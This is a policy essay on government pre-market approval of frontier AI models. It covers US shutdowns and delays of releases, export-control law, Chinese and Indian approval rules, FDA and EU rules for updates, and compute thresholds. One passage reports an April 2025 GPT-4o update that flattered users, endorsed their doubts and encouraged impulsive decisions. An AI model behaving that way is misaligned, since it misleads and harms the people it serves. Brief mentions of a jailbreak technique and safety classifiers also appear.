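Little changed before the models came back. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of attempts but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. It describes no change to the underlying model. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help its testers, and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. On June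 26 officials allowed roughly 100 companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. They lifted the controls on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

The shutdown cut off all access to these two models, but it probably had little effect on the use of AI. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor, so for 19 days they had to use the next best model instead of the best. The order may have mattered more inside Anthropic, because it barred foreign employees from working with the company's best models, whereas ordinary pre-market approval lets a company use its own unreleased product. If the order had lasted for months, it might have slowed research directly. Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for an FDA-style review in 2023, predicted that it would push Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to go home.

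Carpenter and Ezell describe approval as testing combined with a veto. In June 2026 the US government had both powers but did not combine them. CAISI could test models but had no power to stop them. Lutnick had that power and did not need a test to use it. Sexton (2026) notes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the officials who received Amazon's warning had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. Anthropic lost its product three days after launch, even though it had cooperated with government testing beforehand.

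### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Commerce can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect, as it did in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. The act also exempts most of these decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court.

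It isn't clear that export controls apply to a hosted model. When a foreigner types a question into Fable 5, the weights stay on a server and the user receives only the answer. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that raises this doubt because the software never leaves the country. Commerce took a similar view of cloud computing in 2009, when it advised that renting out computing capacity is not an export. The government's best argument is probably that the answers can be controlled technology. A working method for breaking into a protected system could be as useful to a foreign intelligence service as a blueprint. But that argument fits some answers much better than others, and the letter covered every use of the models, including requests for recipes and homework help.

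Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. The government lifted the controls a week later. In late July, Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled.

If hosted access counts as an export, the Commerce Department can already restrict access to any hosted American model, and can do so in an afternoon. Otherwise officials need a new law or the developer's cooperation. Export restrictions are meant for foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider controls that establish who their users are. A company with such controls could keep serving Americans under the same kind of order, so the next one might cause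 much less delay.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Quartz reported that officials and OpenAI both considered GPT-5.6 roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The government wanted to keep those capabilities away from criminals and hostile states, according to Fortune (2026).

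On June 26 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company called the arrangement voluntary, but Altman began his announcement with "Bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI executives told reporters that the voluntary process described in Trump's order didn't exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

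Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls it the first American frontier model released through a government access process. OpenAI had planned its open launch for June 26, so the request delayed it by 13 days. Delays are rarely this easy to measure, but Altman had announced the date that OpenAI missed. Peltzman had to model how many drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law.

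If OpenAI was still finishing and testing the model during the month of previews before June 26, the previews delayed its release little or not at all. A 30-day review may therefore delay a release by much less than 30 days if the developer hands over the model early enough.

The administration finished its framework by the August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the government had not disclosed the tests or said when companies would start using them. Officials showed the document to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White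 House to publish it, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and one of the open questions Conner listed then was which models it covers. Drug companies know from the start what evidence the FDA will want, but a small AI developer that has never seen the framework can't prepare for it and may lose time that a larger competitor saves.

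OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was an obvious candidate for review because it was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. That rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch on September 3, describes internal and external testing but doesn't mention a government review. This omission is only weak evidence that no review took place, because OpenAI still had its testing agreement with CAISI and the framework is confidential. If officials did review Astra, how long they took is unknown.

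OpenAI chose to slow Astra's release. It added safety tests after concluding that the model might reach the Critical level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It also gave the model to a limited set of organizations first so they could address vulnerabilities, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports, and planned to open it to paying customers within days. Anthropic has limited later versions of Mythos, including the latest, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to vetted organizations. It is also unclear how long officials spent on those models. A limited release in the autumn does not prove that the government applied pressure, because companies restricted access to dangerous models before the government asked them to, as Anthropic did in April.

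### Licensing without a license

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the administration has created a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. In its view, no single step amounts to licensing, but OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. A source cited by Tom's Hardware said that Washington had warned OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. The think tank's reading fits June and July well, when the companies had products ready for the public but waited for permission while officials decided who could use them. It fits the autumn less well, because there is no public sign that officials gave or withheld permission for Astra.

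The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes all licensing but considers the present arrangement worse in some ways than formal licensing. The FDA at least has to base its decisions on technical grounds, publish its reasoning and allow appeals. Nobody outside the government knows why it considered Fable 5 too dangerous in June but safe enough in July. Cato also infers that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but the Anthropic case is weak evidence for this because Anthropic had taken the tests.

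Politics may explain more of the government's action over Fable 5. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". Sexton notes that officials took no similar action over GPT-5.5, although its abilities were close to Fable 5's. Rasser agrees that an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but argues that the government needed a better process even if its technical case was sound.

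Sexton and Rasser want Congress to create that process. Rasser proposes an agency for AI security reviews with emergency powers written for the purpose. Critics often object that industry would capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the existing system is already open to capture, since one company's unverified claim about another company's product was enough to take that product off the market. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law.

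Sexton would make vetting mandatory and have either CAISI or licensed private auditors do it. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget far too small; it would need at least $100 million a year. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would also use private auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model, even during development. But the bill would create a power of recall rather than pre-market approval, because nobody would have to judge a model safe before its release.

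Sexton states that the goal is not to slow AI development, but a law could delay models more than the improvised system has. In 2026, officials released both companies' models within three weeks, perhaps because they had no required tests to complete and were under pressure from customers. An agency with a legal duty to establish safety might ask for more evidence, as the FDA did after 1962. But a published standard would let companies run the tests while they were still finishing a model, and unpredictable interventions can also cause delay by leading companies to hold products back. There are too few American cases to show which effect is larger.

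### Release intervals before and after June

If the events of June had slowed the industry noticeably, flagship models should have arrived further apart afterwards. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 System Card* when it launched that model on March 5. GPT-5.5 followed in the spring, and OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. On that schedule, the two releases after GPT-5.4 would have taken 113 days, an average of about 57 days each. Astra came 69 days after June 26, but only 56 days after the public got GPT-5.6. The interval grew or stayed about the same, depending on which date starts the count, and some of the wait for Astra was OpenAI's own choice.

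Anthropic's record is similar. It released Opus 4.6 on February 5, then three more flagships (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) in the 124 days to June 9, an average of one every 41 days. By September 3, the comparison table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* included both Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Those two came out within 86 days of Fable 5, an average of at least one every 43 days, even though the shutdown took up 19 of those days.

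These figures can't rule out a small effect. The intervals between releases varied widely before anyone intervened. In 2025, OpenAI waited 97 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, then only 29 days before GPT-5.2. A two-week delay would not stand out among differences that large. Developers were also using AI for more of their own programming, which may have sped up their work enough to hide a delay. Grabowski and colleagues could compare American drug companies with British ones, but there is no obvious control group here, because every leading American developer knew about the letter to Anthropic.

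The figures make it unlikely that holding back models slowed development much, at least over one summer. Holding each finished model for a few weeks would slow development only if the wait reduced the money, staff or experience that went into the next one. Kahn suggested in June that the order might make investors less enthusiastic about Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially to go public.

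### India's two-week permission rule

In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot gave an answer about whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and ministers objected. On March 1 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told internet platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, but the government had no procedure for granting it. The ministry gave platforms 15 days to report on their compliance.

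The ministry did not define either word, name the tests or create an office to receive applications. Entrepreneurs in India and abroad protested. Within days the responsible minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the demand applied to large platforms and not to start-ups. Because it was an advisory, it was also unclear whether anyone could enforce it. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead. The requirement lasted two weeks, too short to reveal any effect on releases or to show whether the ministry could have stopped possible applicants, including Google, from releasing a model.

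### China's security assessment

China has the longest record of approving general-purpose AI services. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees internet censorship, and six other agencies issued rules that took effect on August 15. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot. The rules do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train and test a model without approval under these rules.

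The company first assesses itself and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with documents on its training data and safeguards. Officials there examine the file and try out the model, then pass the case to the national office for further review. A technical standard from February 2024 requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of another set that it ought to answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

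A computer can ask a model a few thousand questions in hours, so most of the wait comes from preparation, repeated attempts and official review. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. Researchers have calculated typical waits for the FDA, but no one outside the Chinese government can do the same for these reviews, because the Cyberspace Administration publishes the date each service completed its filing but not the date the company applied.

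Ernie Bot, the search company Baidu's chatbot, gives a rough measure of how long approval can delay a release. Baidu presented it on March 16, 2023, and limited access to invited users while the government wrote its rules. Ernie Bot and several competing chatbots opened to the public on August 31, 168 days after Baidu's presentation and 16 days after the rules took effect. Approval probably doesn't account for the entire wait, since Baidu might have limited access anyway while it improved the product and found enough computing power. The technology still advanced during the delay, and Baidu introduced a better underlying model, Ernie 3.5, in June. Ernie Bot reached 100 million users about four months after it opened to the public.

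Apple's wait has been much longer. The company introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, in the United States in October 2024. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so Apple partnered with the Chinese company Alibaba there and applied for approval. In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration was holding up the application because of the trade dispute with the United States. The features were still unavailable to Chinese customers at the end of the year. Better test results could not have settled that dispute, because it was political, like the one over genetically modified crops in Europe.

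For domestic companies, approval has become routine. About 64 services completed the filing in 2023 and another 238 in 2024, and the total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. The system probably hasn't kept AI from Chinese users, although the list doesn't include services that companies abandoned or never submitted. It hasn't kept Chinese developers from building strong models either. Moonshot works under these rules, and its Kimi K2.7 model could reproduce the findings that led Washington to shut down Fable 5. Most businesses are also spared the full process, because a company that builds a product on a model with an approved filing can usually just register the product with a local office. By the end of 2024, 105 products had gone through this shorter procedure.

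## Discrete products and continuous updates

A Chinese company that registers its chatbot with a local office relies on the approval officials gave to the underlying model. This shortcut makes sense only while the model behaves as it did when they tested it. All pre-market approval depends on a similar assumption. The regulator sees test results from a few examples of a product and lets the firm sell the rest on the assumption that they are the same.

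Drug molecules and inserted genes fit this assumption well. A company that alters a drug's molecule has a new drug and must apply again. Reactors change more, since their owners replace pumps and control systems over the decades. In the United States, owners need the NRC's permission for a change that raises the risk of an accident more than minimally.

Drug companies do make smaller changes, such as moving production to another factory. The FDA sorts these by risk. A company waits for approval before a major change, notifies the agency of a moderate one, and reports minor ones once a year. This works because chemists can check that tablets from the new factory contain the same molecule and dissolve at the same rate. AI developers have no comparable check that two versions of a model will behave alike.

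### What can change after release

The weights are only one part of the system that users of a hosted model interact with. The developer can train the weights further or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It can also adjust the safety filters, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, or connect the model to a search engine or a program that runs code. Customers also change the system by fine-tuning their own versions or giving the model their own documents to consult. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a similar list of changeable parts for medical products.

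The effort put into a change doesn't reliably predict its effect. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and alter the answers every user gets, while weeks of further training may make little noticeable difference.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update combined many smaller adjustments to training, which the company had tested separately.

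OpenAI began releasing the fifth update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

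The update had passed OpenAI's pre-release tests, which included automated evaluations, checks for dangerous answers and a trial with a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. One probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.

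A regulator reading the same results would probably have approved the update too. A 30-day review would only have delayed the problem, unless officials had tested for flattery or taken the uneasy experts more seriously. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. If a rule had let developers decide which changes were too small to need review, OpenAI might well have exempted this one.

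### Twenty changes a year

Suppose a developer makes 20 changes a year, evenly spaced, and every change needs a review that takes 30 days. A new change is ready every 18.25 days, but one review team working on one change at a time can finish only 12 a year. If the developer submits the first change on day 0, it submits change number *n* on day 18.25(*n* − 1), and the team approves it on day 30*n*. The wait for that change is therefore

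*W*(*n*) = 30*n* − 18.25(*n* − 1) = 30 + 11.75(*n* − 1) days.

The first change waits 30 days for approval, and the twentieth waits 253. At the end of the first year, the team has approved 12 changes and is reviewing another, with seven more in the queue. The fortieth change, at the end of the second year, waits 488 days.

A second team would remove the queue. Two teams can finish 24 reviews a year, so each change would wait only 30 days. The government can add a team by hiring more reviewers, as it did with drug user fees. A constant delay of a month would not slow development unless the developer had to see each change in use before starting the next. Each change would then take 18.25 days of work and 30 days of review, so the developer could make only seven or eight changes a year instead of 20.

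Developers would probably respond by releasing changes in bundles. Four releases a year with five changes each would need 120 days of review, leaving one review team plenty of time. The average change would wait about 67 days, a little over half of that while the developer finishes the other changes in the bundle. Reviewing changes together could also reveal problems that appear only in combination, such as the one OpenAI suspected had occurred in April 2025.

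Urgent repairs don't fit well into any of these schedules. A regulator could let developers return to a previously approved version without a new review. That rule would have covered OpenAI's restoration of the older GPT-4o, but not the new instructions the company sent out the night before. Because most updates fix something, exempting repairs from review would require somebody to decide which updates count as repairs.

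Under the opposite rule, no later change needs review, so a developer could win approval for a modest model and then replace it piece by piece. Suppose each of the 20 changes raises the model's score on a test of hacking ability by 5 percent. By the end of the year, the score is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times the approved model's score. Requiring review only for changes of more than 10 percent wouldn't help, because no single change is that large.

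The regulator can narrow this loophole by comparing each new version with the last one it approved. Two 5 percent changes compound to 10.25 percent, so every second change would need a review. One team could just manage the resulting ten reviews a year. But the comparison would miss changes that the test doesn't measure. For example, a test of hacking ability would not have shown that a model had started to flatter people.

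Aviation regulators have dealt with gradual change for much longer. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system for frontier models based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types. The regulator would approve a large training run before it began, agree with the developer on requirements and tests, and then set conditions for the model's release and for safety measures afterwards. The paper cites American commercial aviation's two deaths since 2010 as evidence that certification works.

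That record leaves out the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the original certificate, which let its officials concentrate on what was new. Late in development, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia that killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. An approval system that accepts changes to an old product can therefore save some time at first but lead to a much longer delay later.

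### American rules for changing medical software

The FDA has faced the update problem with medical software for years. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Most AI devices reach the market after the FDA agrees that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The agency calls this clearance and reserves "approval" for a stricter process for high-risk devices, but in both cases the company has to wait for the FDA's consent. Significant changes generally need a new submission. For a cleared device, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change is significant.

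In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot program to assess software companies as well as their products. A company that showed good engineering practices and monitored its software in use would get a lighter review of each product. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Samsung and Roche. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) attributes the small number to the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires an agency to get permission from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or firms the same questions.

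During the pilot, every product still went through the ordinary review, and officials prepared a mock file alongside it to see whether the lighter review would have been enough. They found that a short summary of a company's appraisal raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen the appraisal process. Reviewers needed either a full report or a plain statement that the company had passed.

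The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 because it concluded that the approach would not work without new legislation. Under existing law, it could use the approach only for new kinds of device, so it had few to test. Any special conditions it set for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies it had never appraised. It could not require companies to provide the extra information the appraisals needed. Participants volunteered a lot of it, but their records were hard to compare.

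That December, Congress authorized a narrower approach that lets a company include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. The FDA judges the plan together with the device, and later changes that follow the plan do not need another submission. The agency had accepted a few such plans from 2020 onward, before the law existed, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

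For example, the developer of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the original version. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the plan's conditions. The new version had to meet the targets set for the old one for detecting the disease in people who have it and ruling it out in people who don't. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developer also had to check that the update performed no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

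These conditions are possible because Fibresolve has only one use. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan does not cover new uses, learning without supervision or unrestricted replacement of the model. A company that wanted to move its medical product from one general-purpose model to a much more capable successor would probably have to go back to the FDA.

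Few companies use the plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4 percent) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The share seems to be rising, since IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, puts it at 10.2 percent of new clearances in 2025. Dabek and colleagues could not identify why so few companies use the plans. One reason may be that a company has to predict its changes before it has seen how the product performs.

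Most manufacturers avoid the problem by not updating the software. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, reports that devices on the market are generally locked once a regulator has authorized them. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* attributes the same practice in the European Union to the cost and paperwork of having an update assessed. Approval has thus slowed medical AI after release as well as before it. But a locked model can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or start treating different patients.

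None of this experience comes from general-purpose language models. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in the autumn of 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, which produces text or images. The nearest case may be a chest X-ray program that the agency cleared in September. It is reportedly one of the first such programs derived from a foundation model, a broadly trained model that developers adapt to many tasks (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). The program only finds and marks abnormalities such as lung nodules. In November the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to software that drafts radiology reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation can speed up the agency's work on an application, but it does not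 allow the company to sell the product.

Uncertainty about the rules, as well as slow review, helps explain the absence of generative devices. A lawyer who advises medical technology companies told MedTech Dive that many are staying with administrative tools, which need no authorization, until the FDA clarifies its requirements, because nobody wants to go first. Their delay begins before they submit anything for review.

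A medical product built on someone else's hosted model can also change without its manufacturer doing anything. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how manufacturers should detect such changes. Covington reports that the manufacturer would have to evaluate its finished device, not the foundation model, although the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about it. Manufacturers could also sign contracts that require notice of updates, or keep using a fixed, dated version of the model. Some AI developers offer such versions to business customers but eventually retire them.

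The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring might mean repeating the tests at intervals or having doctors check a sample of the device's answers. For later changes to a device, the options range from a note in the manufacturer's records to authorization in advance. Lighter review might let generative devices arrive sooner than the old rules would allow. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the agency has offered this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is explicitly not a proposal to change policy, and Covington expects that formal rules could take years.

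### When a modified model counts as new in Europe

The EU's AI Act has separate tests for AI systems in high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider described in advance do not require a new assessment, much as under an American change plan. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be, so a provider can't be sure how much freedom a broadly worded plan would give it.

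Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The Act sets that threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for the most capable models, and the guidelines set it at 10²³ for other general-purpose models. When it published the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit.

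A different part of the guidelines covers the original developer's own updates. It generally treats further training as part of the life of the same model, which begins with the large initial training run. On that reading, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did not create a new model, even though OpenAI had to withdraw it within days. The developer must keep its documentation up to date and, for the most capable models, continue to assess and reduce serious risks.

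The one-third figure is the Commission's interpretation and does not appear in the Act. The Commission can revise it without new legislation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Those duties do not require official approval before release, even for a modification that counts as a new model.

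A test based on the amount of computation is easier to apply than a test of behavior, because a company can count its own operations before release. It also exempts most small modifications from paperwork. But a developer can change a model's behavior a great deal with little computation. If Europe ever added a veto to the present test, the veto would delay very few changes.

### Reviewing only the major releases

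A regulator that wanted to delay general-purpose models without freezing them would probably review each new flagship and let most later updates through. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged more than a month between flagships. At that pace, one team per developer could usually finish a 30-day review before the next model arrived. If the reviews started only when the models were ready for release, the public would get each flagship a month later.

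However, the developer decides what to call a flagship. If a rule applied only to new models, OpenAI would have had a good reason to present GPT-5.5 as an update to GPT-5.4. The regulator would therefore need its own definition of a new model, based on computation, test scores or both. A definition based on computation would miss improvements that come from better instructions and tools, and test scores would not reflect changes the tests don't measure. Using both would catch more but would require more reviews.

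Change plans work less well for general-purpose models than for medical devices. Fibresolve's developer could promise to keep the device's accuracy for one disease above a stated level. The developer of a general-purpose model can't make a comparable promise for every use, so a plan would either cover a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking, or be too vague to enforce. A plan limited to dangerous abilities could still hold back the updates that mattered most to the regulator, but nearly all the others would reach users as fast as they do now.

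## Identifiable applicants and the physical trail of large training runs

A regulator can review every flagship product only if it knows who is building one and the developer submits it. Drug companies and reactor builders almost always apply, partly because their projects are too large to hide and partly because approval gives them things they can't get any other way. The leading AI developers are about as easy to find, at least for now, but approval would give them much less.

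### What the applicant gets in return

Insurers will pay for an approved drug, which is how most American patients can afford one. US law can also extend a drug's patent by up to five years to replace some of the time spent on trials and review, and it usually stops generic manufacturers from relying on the company's trial results for the first five years after approval. A reactor's owner needs a license to load fuel and sell power to the grid, and lenders are reluctant to finance a plant that may never run.

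AI developers already sell their models without approval, and exclusive rights would be worth little to them. OpenAI released its flagship models about 57 days apart in the first half of 2026, and five years of protection from copies doesn't help much when a company replaces its own models that quickly.

Waiting for approval also does more harm when products have short lives and competitors don't have to wait. A drug with 12 years of exclusive sales loses about 0.7 percent of that time to a 30-day review. An AI developer whose competitor will release a better model in 57 days loses more than half of its time in the lead. If the competitor also has to wait 30 days, the developer still gets its full 57 days, starting a month later. A rule that covers everyone therefore harms developers much less than one that leaves out a foreign competitor.

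Governments could attach other benefits to approval, such as buying only approved models or limiting the damages a developer owes when an approved model causes harm. A developer would keep these benefits with its next model if that model were also approved. Frequent releases would also give the regulator some leverage. Carpenter and Ezell attribute the drug industry's good behavior partly to its need for future approvals, and an AI developer would need another approval within weeks. Without benefits tied to approval, the regulator would have to rely mostly on penalties, which work best on companies with a lot to lose.

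### Five leading developers

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power five of the top frontier developers use, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. These estimates are rough, and the plausible range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million.

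All five belong to American companies. About half a dozen Chinese developers are some months behind, so a regulator with worldwide authority might have a dozen regular applicants. An American regulator could reach the leaders without that authority.

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. A newcomer would need far more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released.

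Companies that trail the frontier spend much less. Denain and Wu also examined two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, using figures from their stock market filings. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year and Z.AI spent $216 million. Their final runs took up 23 and 12 percent of those sums, or roughly $30 million each. Many more companies can afford $30 million than $5 billion, so the list of applicants would grow quickly if a regulator also covered models somewhat below the frontier.

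Regulators also know much less about AI developers than about banks. Carpenter and Ezell note that American bank regulators see hundreds or thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter, and that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Drug companies became easier to supervise once the law required paperwork from them, and AI developers might too, but a new regulator would start with little information.

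### What outsiders can see of a training run

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is around the scale that the largest runs have recently passed. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a well-managed run might achieve 35 percent of that. The run therefore takes

10²⁶ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 80 million chip-hours.

Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, so the run would cost $120 million to $240 million. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 37,000 chips running day and night. They would draw at least 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

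All this would be hard to assemble secretly. The chip manufacturer knows who bought the chips, the local authority has the building permits, and the utility has to supply the power. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of their hardware from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a few other companies, which could tell a regulator about any customer using tens of thousands of chips at once. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that these providers might notice a large run even if the developer didn't report it.

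Outsiders can more easily see how much computing power a company has than how the company uses it. The 37,000 chips in the example are only about 2 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly that year between research and serving its users, and a regulator couldn't distinguish the two by reading an electricity meter. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably account for less than half of the world's AI computing power, so there are other large users as well. A regulator could use permits and power lines to identify which companies could train a frontier model, but it would need records from the developer or the computing provider to learn when a company had started training one.

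Smuggling also leaves discrepancies in trade records. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calls this consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips. If each chip cost $40,000 including its share of the server, $3 billion would buy about 75,000 chips, enough for two training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time.

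### Turning computation into a duty to apply

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. It suits an approval system because a developer has to reserve chips before training begins and so knows in advance whether it will exceed the threshold. *Certified Safe* proposes using a threshold to decide which training runs need advance approval. The developer would have to give the regulator details of the model and a timetable, forecast how the model's abilities would grow, and show that security measures were in place.

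Governments have so far used training-compute thresholds to impose reporting and other duties. They could instead require developers to apply for approval at a threshold like the EU's 10²⁵ operations or the 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 order.

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly. Biden's threshold covered no existing model when *Certified Safe* came out in 2024. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the EU's threshold and another 22 that might be. It has projected that more than 200 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030. A regulator could limit its workload by raising the threshold, but cheaper training is a reason to lower it.

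### How thresholds erode

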